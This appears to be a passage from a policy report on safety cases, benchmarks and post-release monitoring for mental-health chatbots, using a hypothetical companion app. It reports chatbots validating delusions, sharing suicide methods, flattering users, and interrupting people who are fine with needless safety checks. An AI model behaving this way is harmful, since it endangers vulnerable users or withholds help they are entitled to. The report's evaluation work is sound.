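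The company then needs to set limits on the risk it will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for describing tolerable risk vaguely and without probabilities. British safety regulation uses the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If Wren's maker could prevent ten psychiatric hospital admissions a year by spending $400,000 a year on crisis staff, it would have trouble calling $40,000 per admission grossly disproportionate. If the same spending prevented only one admission every ten years, the company would have a better argument for not hiring the staff.

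In safety engineering, the company responsible for a system normally decides which remaining risks to accept. But Wren's users would bear these risks, mostly without knowing about them, so the company asks an outside panel of clinicians, statisticians and users to set the limits before anyone sees results. The panel allows the new version to make users lonelier by at most 0.1 SD, to endorse delusional beliefs in at most 2% of relevant test replies, and to cause at most one additional case of psychosis per 100,000 users a year.

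In long test conversations, the share of replies endorsing a delusion rises from 1% in the first session to 4% in the sixtieth. The engineers find that the memory feature has been storing beliefs as facts, such as "the user's neighbors are spying on her". After they change it, the share in the sixtieth session falls to 1.5%. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) recommends that companies test this way, flagging narrowly defined behaviors in each reply and adding them up over time, because the harm depends on the user and on the whole course of the conversations. But *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which describes another set of tests, says that its tests measure precursors of harm, and that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

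So the company randomly assigns 8,000 consenting adults to the old or new Wren for three months. Loneliness ends up 0.03 SD higher with the new version, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.07. The whole interval is below the 0.1 limit, so the claim holds for the average user. But only about 480 people in each group use Wren emotionally. Among them, the difference is 0.08 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.21.

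Under an evidence-of-harm standard, the company could go ahead, since nobody has shown that the new version makes these users lonelier. In a safety case, the claim fails on the same result, because the true effect could be twice the limit. The company could run another trial with about 1,570 emotional users in each group. That would probably prove the claim if the new version made no difference, but probably not if the true effect is 0.08 SD.

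The trial enrolled nobody under 18 and nobody in acute crisis, so it can't support a claim about either group. The company could restrict the new version to adults, but if it only asks for a birth date and 5% of users are children who enter a false one, 100,000 children will still get it. For people in crisis, the company would have to show that Wren detects the danger as it develops and that users reach help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found no benchmark that compared companion apps with general-purpose models under identical conditions, so the company may be unable to show that Wren's safeguards are even average.

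The claim about incentives also fails, even before anyone has found a harmed user. Wren's managers get bonuses for increasing daily use, and the company trains the model partly on user ratings, even though most people in Ibrahim's experiment chose to continue with the agreeable chatbot. The company could drop daily use from its bonus targets and give its head of safety a veto over releases. IT Home reports that OpenAI's September guidelines would similarly make responsibility for the safety case part of managers' performance reviews.

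The company would need to monitor Wren by checking its conversations with users and contacting a sample of them, because it can't rely on public records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examined incidents in which conversational AI encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general reports, it had one individual case left from 2024 and three from 2025.

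Finally, the company has to show that it could withdraw the new version. It needs to set thresholds for withdrawal and keep the old version available. If the new version proves harmful after the old one has been shut down, the company's only alternative may be to take Wren offline entirely.

### Why the company has to ask for a limited release

The panel's limit for psychosis is one additional case per 100,000 users a year, or 20 among Wren's two million. Suppose that 25 in 100,000 people like Wren's users would have a first episode each year anyway. By the earlier formula, researchers would need about 40 million people in each group to detect a rise from 25 to 26. Even if the company randomly assigned all two million users to one version or the other for a year, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 7 per 100,000. The company therefore can't show before release that Wren stays within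 the limit, and it couldn't show this on its own afterwards.

The developer can instead argue that the release will be small enough that an undetected harm would hurt few people before the next review. Suppose none of the 4,000 people who used the new version in the trial developed psychosis. By the rule of three, the risk over three months could still be as high as 3 in 4,000. At that rate, a full release could harm 1,500 people, while a release to 20,000 people could harm about 15.

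Suppose the panel is willing to risk at most 15 cases before the next review. If *n* people have already used the new version for three months without a case, the company can release it to *N* people as long as

*N* × 3/*n* ≤ 15, so *N* ≤ 5*n*.

Each release can therefore be five times as large as the group before it: 20,000 people, then 100,000, then 500,000, and then everyone. At three months per stage, everyone would have the new version nine months after the first release.

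The calculation would be harder in practice because about one of the first 20,000 users and six of the next 100,000 would develop psychosis within three months whatever Wren did. The company would have to compare users of the new version with similar people who still had the old one, and it would need more time to reach the same confidence. Harms that take a year to develop could also go undetected at every stage. The panel might refuse to risk even 15 cases if the new version offered users little more than a warmer tone.

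### Compared with what?

A company can make the same chatbot look beneficial or harmful depending on the comparison it chooses. Suppose distressed users of the new Wren improve by an average of 3.0 points on a questionnaire over three months, and researchers know how similar people do with each alternative.

| Comparator | Average improvement | Verdict on the new Wren (3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 2.0 | Helpful |
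| Search engine | 2.2 | Helpful, by a smaller margin |
| Friend | 3.5 | Slightly worse |
| Therapist | 6.0 | Much worse |
| Previous version | 3.2 | Slightly worse |

The right comparator depends on the decision. If a regulator is considering whether to ban Wren, it should ask what users would do without Wren. Suppose 50% would have no support, 25% would use a search engine, 20% would talk to a friend and 5% would see a therapist. Their average improvement would be 2.55 points, so Wren would be better than what it replaced. If the company is deciding whether to release the new version, it should compare that version with the old one, which did better. The company could therefore have a good case for keeping Wren on sale even if its case for the update is bad.

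That average also includes people who would be better off without Wren. Of Wren's emotional users, 5% (12,000 people) would otherwise see a therapist, and they would improve by three points less with Wren than with a therapist. The company could reduce this loss by having Wren encourage people to start or continue treatment.

Comparing each version only with the last one can also miss harm that builds up over several updates. If each update is allowed to make users lonelier by up to 0.1 SD, five updates could make them lonelier by 0.5 SD without any of them breaking the limit. The company should compare each new version with both the last version and a fixed reference, such as the first version the panel accepted.

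Comparing a chatbot with a therapist is often unrealistic. In *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) imagine an anxious, sometimes paranoid patient who is snowed in and afraid of running out of medication. The partner who usually helps is stranded at work. A chatbot might give poor advice, such as calling the partner, but the patient could not have seen a therapist during the snowstorm.

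*A clinically validated framework* rejects the idea that a chatbot need only do no worse than an untrained person, such as a friend. Chatbots are always available, serve many people at once, and are considered authoritative by many users. In one night, a faulty update can give thousands of people bad advice that a friend would have given to only one. That is a good reason to set absolute limits on dangerous behavior, such as helping someone plan a suicide. Gradual effects such as loneliness have no obvious absolute limit, so they still require a comparison.

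### Alignment plausibility

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a standard for AI in healthcare under which a developer would have to show that it had specified the system's values, trained the system to follow them, and set up oversight to detect drift and gradual harm. The paper compares these steps with the professional codes, training and supervision that help make human therapists safe. The values would need to be more specific than "be helpful". For example, a clinical code could instruct a model to withhold reassurance that would feed a fear.

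A safety case can argue that a system can't cause harm, that outside controls prevent it from doing so, or that people can trust it not to. The first argument won't work for a chatbot, since any model that can discuss suicide can do it badly. Outside controls such as a daily time limit or a ban on overnight notifications could reduce harm that builds up over months, even if nobody trusted the model. The objection that controls alone miss this kind of harm applies mainly to filters, which catch single messages.

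Their standard would expose some of Wren's weaknesses. The company might have a written rule against encouraging dependence, but it trains the model on user ratings, which can reward the model for doing so. Using another AI as the judge in training might not solve this. Williams and colleagues warn that if similar incentives shaped the judge, alignment is "effectively supervising itself". Oversight that checks one message at a time would also fail. A trial might show that users became lonelier, but examining the training could help explain why and identify what to change.

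They go too far, though, in arguing that values, training and oversight are together enough for trust. They borrow the idea from biological plausibility, the explanation of how a treatment could work, and such explanations can be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. A randomized trial then found that patients on two of the drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo.

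A chatbot could follow an excellent clinical code and still drive people away by challenging them too often. Williams and colleagues want evidence before and after release that a system follows its values, but such evidence wouldn't show whether users were better off. They leave the choice of measures largely to developers, although regulators could set minimum requirements. They admit that the science of measuring alignment is immature and argue that a demanding standard would encourage companies to develop it. It may, but until the science matures, their approach would be better used to support the claims about incentives and long conversations than to replace a trial.

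### Staged certification

Garcia and colleagues focus on how users differ. A language model tends to give replies that suit typical people. If a man writes that a cartel is after him, most people would consider it sensible to suggest calling the police, but if he has paranoid schizophrenia, that reply may confirm his delusion. Even if the model recognized the delusion, it would have to choose between acknowledging his fear, questioning the belief and changing the subject, and a psychiatrist might choose any of these depending on the patient.

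They conclude that better training can't eliminate the problem, so they propose certifying a chatbot only for particular combinations of use and context. Certification would begin with something like cognitive behavioral therapy for mild depression or anxiety, under close clinical supervision. Developers would then test the chatbot with similar groups, such as people who have both conditions, without assuming that earlier results carried over. Only combinations that passed could be used more widely, perhaps without a clinician. Monitoring would continue throughout, and regulators could withdraw certification if new risks appeared.

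This would work fairly well for a therapy chatbot, whose maker can control who gets it, but Wren's maker can't keep its users within a certified combination. A woman may start by asking for help with a spreadsheet, mention her anxiety in March and become psychotic in June, without ever telling Wren that she has a diagnosis.

The number of combinations is also a problem. Five uses, four groups of patients and three levels of supervision make 60 combinations. If each needed its own trial with two arms of 1,570 people, the company would need nearly 190,000 participants, and it might have to start again after a major update. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to run certification on a large scale.

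Wren's maker could still adopt the order of the stages and the power to reverse them. It could begin with adults who use Wren for ordinary tasks, then include people with mild distress who agree to regular check-ins. But good results in those groups would be weak evidence of safety for people with psychosis, so success at an early stage shouldn't automatically open the next one. If the company never tests Wren with people at high risk, it has to try to keep them from using the new version or admit that it is releasing Wren to them without evidence.

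### Can a safety case become paperwork?

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

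Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturers wrote the case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. They failed to deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed it. Britain's railways had similar problems. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash heard that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

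A chatbot company could easily make the same mistakes. It might assume its assistant is safe because a billion people use it, and pay consultants to write a safety case that nobody on the crisis team reads. Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable and recommends keeping them short, writing them in-house and involving frontline staff. For Wren, the people involved would include the moderators who read complaints and some of the users who talk to it at night.

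The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases damage developers' thinking, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case organizes evidence about risk throughout development. A good one does, but a company that wants to launch in June has a strong reason to collect only favorable evidence. Suppose the new Wren makes users lonelier by exactly the allowed 0.1 SD. A single trial would have about a 2.5% chance of wrongly indicating a smaller effect. If the company ran five trials and reported only the most favorable result, the chance would be about 12%. The company should therefore have to register every trial in advance and include all of them in the safety case.

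Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence has since reviewed and rejected risk cases. A new name would probably change little if the same people wrote the document for the same managers. A regulator could do more by requiring the company to pay a separate team, with access to the same records, to write the best case against release.

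Someone still has to judge between the two. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that the skills to challenge a safety case are often missing. Wren's reviewers would have to understand psychosis, statistics and how companies train language models, and few people know all three. OpenAI's plan to let several senior managers veto a training run gives it more chances to catch a mistake. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. But colleagues who work from the same documents and depend on the same revenue are hardly independent. A regulator could instead employ one panel to review several companies' cases. This would require fewer of these rare experts, and the panel could notice if every company had left out the same hazard.

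## Tests before release and how far to trust them

Many tests of how chatbots handle distress now use another language model to play the suicidal user, because a company can't ask suicidal people to try an untested chatbot. Wren's maker, discussed in the previous section, used simulated conversations to measure how often its assistant endorsed delusions. Such conversations are cheap and can't injure anyone, so a company can run thousands of them before releasing a new version. It is harder to show that the simulated users resemble real ones, or that a good score means people will fare better.

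### How a simulated-user test works

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed mainly by staff at Spring Health, a mental health company. The paper *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version works.

Clinicians first set the mix of simulated users at 30% high risk of suicide, 30% medium risk, 30% low risk, and 10% no risk, as a control group. The developers then created 100 personas and randomly assigned each one traits such as age, money worries, isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. Language models generated the life stories, and clinicians checked the results.

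One model plays the persona while the chatbot under test replies. The developers recommend two conversations per persona, each up to 30 turns long. Early simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told later ones to match the persona's way of writing and to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many now quit in apparent frustration.

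Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human care, converses supportively, and keeps within the limits of an AI. In each of these five areas, the judge checks for the most serious failures first and stops at the first one it finds, which determines the rating. A chatbot that offers a crisis line but never asks whether the user is thinking of suicide would get the worst rating, "high potential for harm", for asking about risk. The developer can see which question the chatbot failed.

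*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an earlier version of the test, used on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In half of the 90 conversations, according to the judge, the chatbot failed to confirm whether the user was suicidal or in danger. In two, it shared information about suicide methods.

VERA-MH's recommended 200 conversations include only 60 with high-risk users. Even if a chatbot passed all 60, its true failure rate with such users could be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. A 5% failure rate would affect about 50,000 of the million or so ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning each week. VERA-MH also starts every conversation from scratch and scores only the chatbot's text, so it can't test memory, pop-up warnings or alerts to human staff.

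### What the 2026 tests found

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* describes SIM-VAIL, a test that looks for harm that builds up during a conversation. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. The researchers ran all 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Replies were most concerning when the user had psychosis or mania, and they got worse as conversations went on.

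The researchers call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. A reply that would help most people can feed one user's problem. For example, most people enjoy enthusiasm about their business plan, but it could encourage a manic user who hasn't slept for three days to empty a savings account. The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five turns, which is good evidence that one early reply can influence the rest.

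Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on SIM-VAIL and Grok 4 did worst. The scores don't measure how often ordinary users get bad replies, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke them. The chatbots tested are also old by now.

Two later studies tested newer models. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, from October 2026, compared companion apps and general-purpose assistants through the interfaces the public uses. Its six personas, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, had either suicidal thoughts or a suicide plan. A judge model reviewed 960 conversations of 20 turns each and flagged harmful behavior such as glorifying suicide or taking the place of professional care.

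In November, Peart and colleagues studied less obvious distress. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote a conversation of 21 messages on everyday topics, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. The user also mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time during the conversation. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

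| System | Crisis conversations with five or more harmful flags | Met the support workers' standard, signs in one message | Met it, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 59% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 | Not tested | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not tested | 26% | 4% |
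| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 41% | 3% |
| Replika | 76.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0–92.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5.5 was one of the two safest systems in an obvious crisis, but when the signs were spread out, it failed to meet the standard 97% of the time. The standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 did at least gently suggest support in 71% of those conversations. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies add to their products, so ChatGPT itself might do better.

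Recognizing a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response. Grok 4.3 recognized the danger in 85% of its crisis conversations, yet every conversation in which the user had a plan was flagged for harm at least five times. Even Claude Sonnet 5, which did best, had at least one flag in 46.7% of its conversations.

A user's delusions can also stop a chatbot from acting on distress it has detected. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of conversations in which the user was equally distressed but delusional in only one. Models detected distress about equally often in both, but the delusions reduced suggestions to seek help by a factor of up to 4.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53–61% for three smaller open models.

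Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying didn't solve the problem. Telling them to check for delusions and then work out how to respond made them validate delusions less, but didn't fully restore their suggestions to seek help. All six models looked safe on this measure when the user was distressed but not delusional, so a developer who tested only with that kind of user would have missed the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these studies, so a company would have to repeat the tests before relying on the results.

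### Do simulated users behave like distressed people?

Clinicians who read the VERA-MH conversations typically rated the simulated users' problems as mostly realistic and their way of communicating as somewhat realistic. They complained mainly about repetition. A more serious problem was that the simulated users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the instructions in only 36.5% of the ratings. A model instructed to play a guarded user may disclose everything, and risk is hardest to detect in guarded users.

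Simulated patients may be too similar to one another, even if each is believable. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients, then compared them with real people who had the same total scores. On a depression questionnaire, at least 99% of the simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, while 47–62% of real people did. A real patient may feel worthless and be unable to concentrate but sleep well.

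Pretending alone doesn't explain why the models were unrealistic. In one study, researchers told healthy students to fake an injury to get a tuition deduction. On a trauma questionnaire, these students answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same scores. The models did so at most 37% as often.

A chatbot tested on these simulated patients will rarely meet someone with only two or three symptoms, so the test probably makes risk too easy to detect. Most of the simulated patients had a one-line description, and VERA-MH's personas are much more detailed. But using more detailed published personas only made the simulated patients somewhat less alike. Giving the model a real patient's symptoms to put into words worked better, restoring between half and two-thirds of the natural variation in interviews. A company could do this with data from consenting patients.

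### Do the scorers agree?

The clinicians who scored VERA-MH's conversations agreed with one another at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with their majority view at 0.81. The judge in the first version agreed with clinicians much less. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was more lenient than clinicians and matched their ratings only 41–60% of the time, depending on the heading.

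The newer judges still missed 15% to 23% of the cases that most clinicians rated potentially very harmful. GPT-4o also gave that rating in about 6% of cases where a clinician had chosen a better one. These errors roughly cancel out when harmful replies are common, but not when they are rare. Suppose a much safer chatbot deserves the worst rating on 20 of 1,000 items. A judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 6% of the rest would report 16 real failures and 59 false ones. People would have to check the flagged transcripts and some of the unflagged ones.

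The choice of judge can also affect the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behavior in SIM-VAIL, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), when Anthropic models served as both the simulated user and the judge. It scored 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 filled both roles, which was still better than the other chatbots. A company that had promised to stay below 1.5 would have passed the first version of the test and failed the second. In the October comparison of companion apps, GPT-5.4 judged GPT-5.5, and the outside experts checked only the definitions of harmful behavior, not the judge's scores.

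Clinicians may also disagree about what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists the same instructions for rating 360 replies from four models. The reliability scores for their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, Jafari and colleagues traced the disagreement to different clinical approaches, which emphasized safety, keeping the user engaged, or the user's culture.

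In July, Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) presented the finding as a major flaw in safety testing and added that more than 100 psychiatrists polled at a conference were almost evenly split. Averaging psychiatrists' ratings doesn't resolve such disagreement. A reply that immediately urges the user to call a hotline averages 3 if one psychiatrist rates it 5 out of 5 and another rates it 1. A bland reply that both consider mediocre gets the same average. A developer who trains a chatbot on such averages may end up with one that neither psychiatrist would recommend.

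Raters agree more on VERA-MH partly because its rubric settles some of these disputes in advance. It treats failing to ask directly about suicidal thoughts as potentially very harmful. A psychiatrist who prefers to build trust first can apply that rule consistently and still think it is wrong. All six raters also worked for Spring Health and trained together. Their agreement shows that clinicians can apply the rubric, but not that the rubric describes good care. For a safety case, the outside panel should choose the clinical approach beforehand and publish its reasons. Jafari's team wants developers to report how well their experts agree and to send contested cases to people for closer review.

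### Does a good transcript mean a good outcome?

None of these tests followed a real user. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) argues that the danger often lies in the course of a conversation rather than in any single reply. It describes a 16-year-old who exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health before his suicide. Most tests stop within a few dozen turns. The worsening replies in SIM-VAIL support the paper's argument, but its ten-turn conversations can't show what happens over thousands of messages.

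They also argue that even a complete transcript is not enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Some of the psychiatric patients at highest risk say the least, while someone whose messages make no sense may be in no danger. After a conversation, they would ask users how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how much they want to keep talking. They would also check how users slept that night and link donated transcripts to health records.

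This argument is about what to measure, and current tests may still be useful. A company could find out by randomly assigning consenting users to one of two versions of a chatbot with very different test scores. If users of the higher-scoring version did better in several such trials, the score would be a reasonable proxy for their well-being. But the two might not match. In the trial by Ibrahim's team, people were less satisfied with their social lives after using an agreeable chatbot, and a judge that rewards supportive replies might have given that chatbot a high score.

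### Company scores and outside findings

According to Peart and colleagues, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 followed its rules on delusions, psychosis and mania 93% of the time, up from 27%. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Morrin and co-authors add that in a 40-turn test run by OpenAI, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got worse as messages accumulated, while the October version stayed more stable.

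The improvement is probably real. Newer models responded better in an obvious crisis and were far less likely to reinforce delusions in Transluce's more than 50,000 simulated conversations, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But a company's score depends on its own rules and on the conversations it chooses. GPT-5's 93% measures compliance with OpenAI's rules, while GPT-5.5's 3% measures responses to scattered hints against an outside standard, so both can be accurate. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests by the company mpathic, in which chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than hints of an eating disorder disguised as dieting or fitness.

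Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot may give a hotline number and then help write a farewell note. If a company counted only hotline referrals, this reply would improve the chatbot's score.

Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic to make its simulated users more realistic. A regulator could require every large company to give independent testers this kind of information, and the testers wouldn't need to see the conversations.

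Companies can also tune a chatbot to a public test. Spring Health tested its own AI on VERA-MH, changed its protocols in response to the results, and then reported a score of 82 out of 100. A company should fix the failures a test reveals, but the new score may exaggerate how well the AI handles cases outside the test. Testers could reduce this problem by keeping some personas secret. The 2025 concept paper warned that it would be "unwise to reduce safety to a single score".

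Some failures show up only in the finished product. Testing the model's replies could not have revealed that ChatGPT for Teens was failing to alert parents, because the alert is not part of the conversation. Outside groups that rate products should set up accounts as families would, with a parent's phone linked to a test account, and check whether the alert arrives.

### When caution hurts the user

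Some indirect evidence suggests that an abrupt refusal can hurt a distressed user. Morrin and co-authors point out that patients tend to do worse when therapy ends prematurely, and that a lost connection can interrupt a crisis line's efforts to calm a caller. But patients may leave therapy early because it is already going badly, and findings about therapists may not apply to chatbots.

Ni and Yang propose a gentler procedure. The chatbot would tell users early that safety rules may limit some topics. If a rule later applied, it would acknowledge the user's distress, explain in plain language that the limit is due to its design and not to anything the user did, and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a trusted person or planning a call to a helpline. Ni and Yang have no evidence yet that this works. Their sample script ends by inviting the user to come back and continue,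 which might encourage dependence.

Tests often penalize excessive caution less than a missed danger. VERA-MH gives its worst rating for missing a risk but rates seeing one that isn't there as only "suboptimal". In the study by Peart's team, a reply stronger than the support workers expected still met the standard, so a chatbot that asked about the user's safety whenever someone requested a recipe would have scored 100%. Missing a suicidal user is usually the worse mistake, but a company should also report how often its chatbot interrupts people who are fine. VERA-MH's recommended run includes only 20 conversations with no-risk users, so even if none produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be about 14%.

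In a trial with consenting adults, a company could compare ways of setting limits. If 20% of users contacted a person for help after an abrupt refusal and 25% did so after a gradual transition, researchers would need about 1,090 people in each group to detect the difference. A large company could easily recruit that many.

### Which claims in a safety case the tests can support

Simulated users work well for testing claims about what a particular version of a chatbot writes. Wren's outside panel set a limit of 2% on the share of relevant test replies that endorse delusions, and Wren's measured rate was 1.5%. At that rate, with about 2,300 such replies, each from a separate conversation, the whole 95% confidence interval would be below the limit. The company could collect these replies before release and repeat the test after every update. It could also run the same personas with the old and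 new versions, which would reveal a decline even if the simulated users were somewhat unrealistic.

A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. If Wren helps a simulated user plan a suicide, it can probably do the same for a real one, so the company should fix the problem before release. Even if Wren passes every test, it may still fail with real users who reveal less than the simulated ones, write differently or have talked to it for months.

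The tests can show that Wren offers users in crisis a suitable phone number, but not that anyone calls it or gets an answer. They also can't show that age checks keep out real children, that users become no lonelier or more dependent than a comparison group, or that the benefits justify the harms. Only studies of people can support those claims. The company should have to pass the simulated tests before it starts a trial with volunteers, and complete that trial before it claims that Wren is safe for emotional use.

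## Monitoring after release and the power to stop

A chatbot can do well in testing and still cause harm that appears only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users excessively. The update had scored well in automated tests and with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began reversing the update three days later. The company could act quickly because anyone could see the fault in a single reply and the old version was still available. A slight rise in psychosis among users would be much harder to notice.

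A company that releases a new version in stages, as Wren's maker would, can compare people who have it with similar people who still have the old one. It should also collect reports of serious events, investigate them, and decide whether to continue, change or withdraw the version. The FDA's advisers wanted the monitoring of a therapy chatbot to match the evidence gathered before release, so a company that measured loneliness in its trial should keep measuring it.

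### What drug and device reporting can find

Regulators of drugs and devices rely heavily on reports of individual injuries. In the United States, these reports don't require proof that the product was to blame. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects voluntarily, while a drug company must report any serious and unexpected one within 15 days of learning about it. Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction.

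Analysts then look for combinations that appear more often than expected. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention hallucinations, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, that is a signal, or a reason to investigate. Reports work best for injuries that are otherwise rare, such as the malformations caused by thalidomide, and badly for common illnesses. The painkiller rofecoxib roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but many older people have these anyway, and its maker withdrew it only in 2004, after a randomized trial. Reports might therefore reveal an unusual delusion about a chatbot, but probably not a rise in depression.

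Most drug side effects never reach a regulator. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Reports also don't include the total number of people taking the drug, so a hundred reports could come from 10,000 users or ten million. Publicity can also sharply increase reporting. New Zealand received 14 reports about a thyroid drug in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in 18 months after the maker changed the inactive ingredients and the news media covered patients' complaints. The active ingredient was the same, and tests found nothing wrong with the tablets.

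Reports about chatbots would have the same problems. But a chatbot company knows how many people used each version and for how long, so it can supply the denominator needed to calculate reporting rates.

### Reporting harm from a chatbot

Whether an event is reportable shouldn't depend on anyone's opinion about its cause. Reportable events could include suicides, suicide attempts that need medical care, psychiatric hospital admissions and serious violence. But at the American suicide rate, about 140,000 out of a billion users would die by suicide each year, far too many to investigate one by one. Individual reports could therefore cover only cases in which the person had discussed the distress, belief or plan with a chatbot. Health records could supply the total number of events.

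Morrin and colleagues point out that people can also get worse through lost sleep, compulsive use or withdrawal from others, even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. Hardly anyone would file a report about a month of bad sleep, so the company should survey a random sample of users instead of relying on reports.

Users, families, coroners and clinicians should be able to report to a body outside the company. Hospitals could add a question about chatbots to their psychiatric intake forms. The company should also have to send that body what it learns. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes internal procedures for concerns raised by users or third parties, but doesn't mention sending them to a regulator.

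Investigators also need the conversations. Consumer Reports recounts that technology companies took years to give a British coroner's court data about the last months of Molly Russell, who died at 14. Once someone files a report, the company should have to preserve the transcript, the chatbot's stored memories, any safety alerts and the exact version of the model. Without that version, nobody can rerun the conversation to see whether the chatbot behaves the same way again. An independent custodian could keep a sealed copy and open it only with the user's consent or, after a death, with permission from the family or a court.

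To find out what happened to users who never file a report, researchers would have to link chats with health records, as Morrin and colleagues propose doing with donated transcripts. The company and the health service could each replace a consenting person's name with the same study number and send their data to a secure research center. A separate office would hold the list matching names to numbers. This would be easiest in a country such as Denmark, which has national health registers. But a user who believes that doctors are spying on him will probably refuse, so the people who consent may be healthier than those who don't.

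### Duties already in force

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Under the accompanying voluntary code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta did not, companies have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to physical or mental health. These rules are the closest equivalent to a drug company's reporting duty. But a company can report an injury only after learning of it and connecting it with its model.

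A California law in force since January 2026 also requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. The law mainly covers catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control, so one user's suicide would normally fall outside it. California's annual reports on crisis referrals don't begin until July 2027. In comments to the FDA, researchers from Stanford HAI (2025) and two other universities called this reporting requirement a step in the right direction, but wanted the reports to be more standardized and available to academics. The public AI Incident Database accepts reports of harm but relies largely on news stories.

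### A stopping rule

Suppose Wren's maker gives its new version to 100,000 people. Health records of similar people suggest that 20 of them would enter a hospital with psychosis or mania during this first stage, whatever Wren did. By chance, one harmless release might produce 15 admissions and another 26. If the admissions are independent, the number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* admissions is

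*P*(*k*) = e^(−20) × 20^*k*/*k*!

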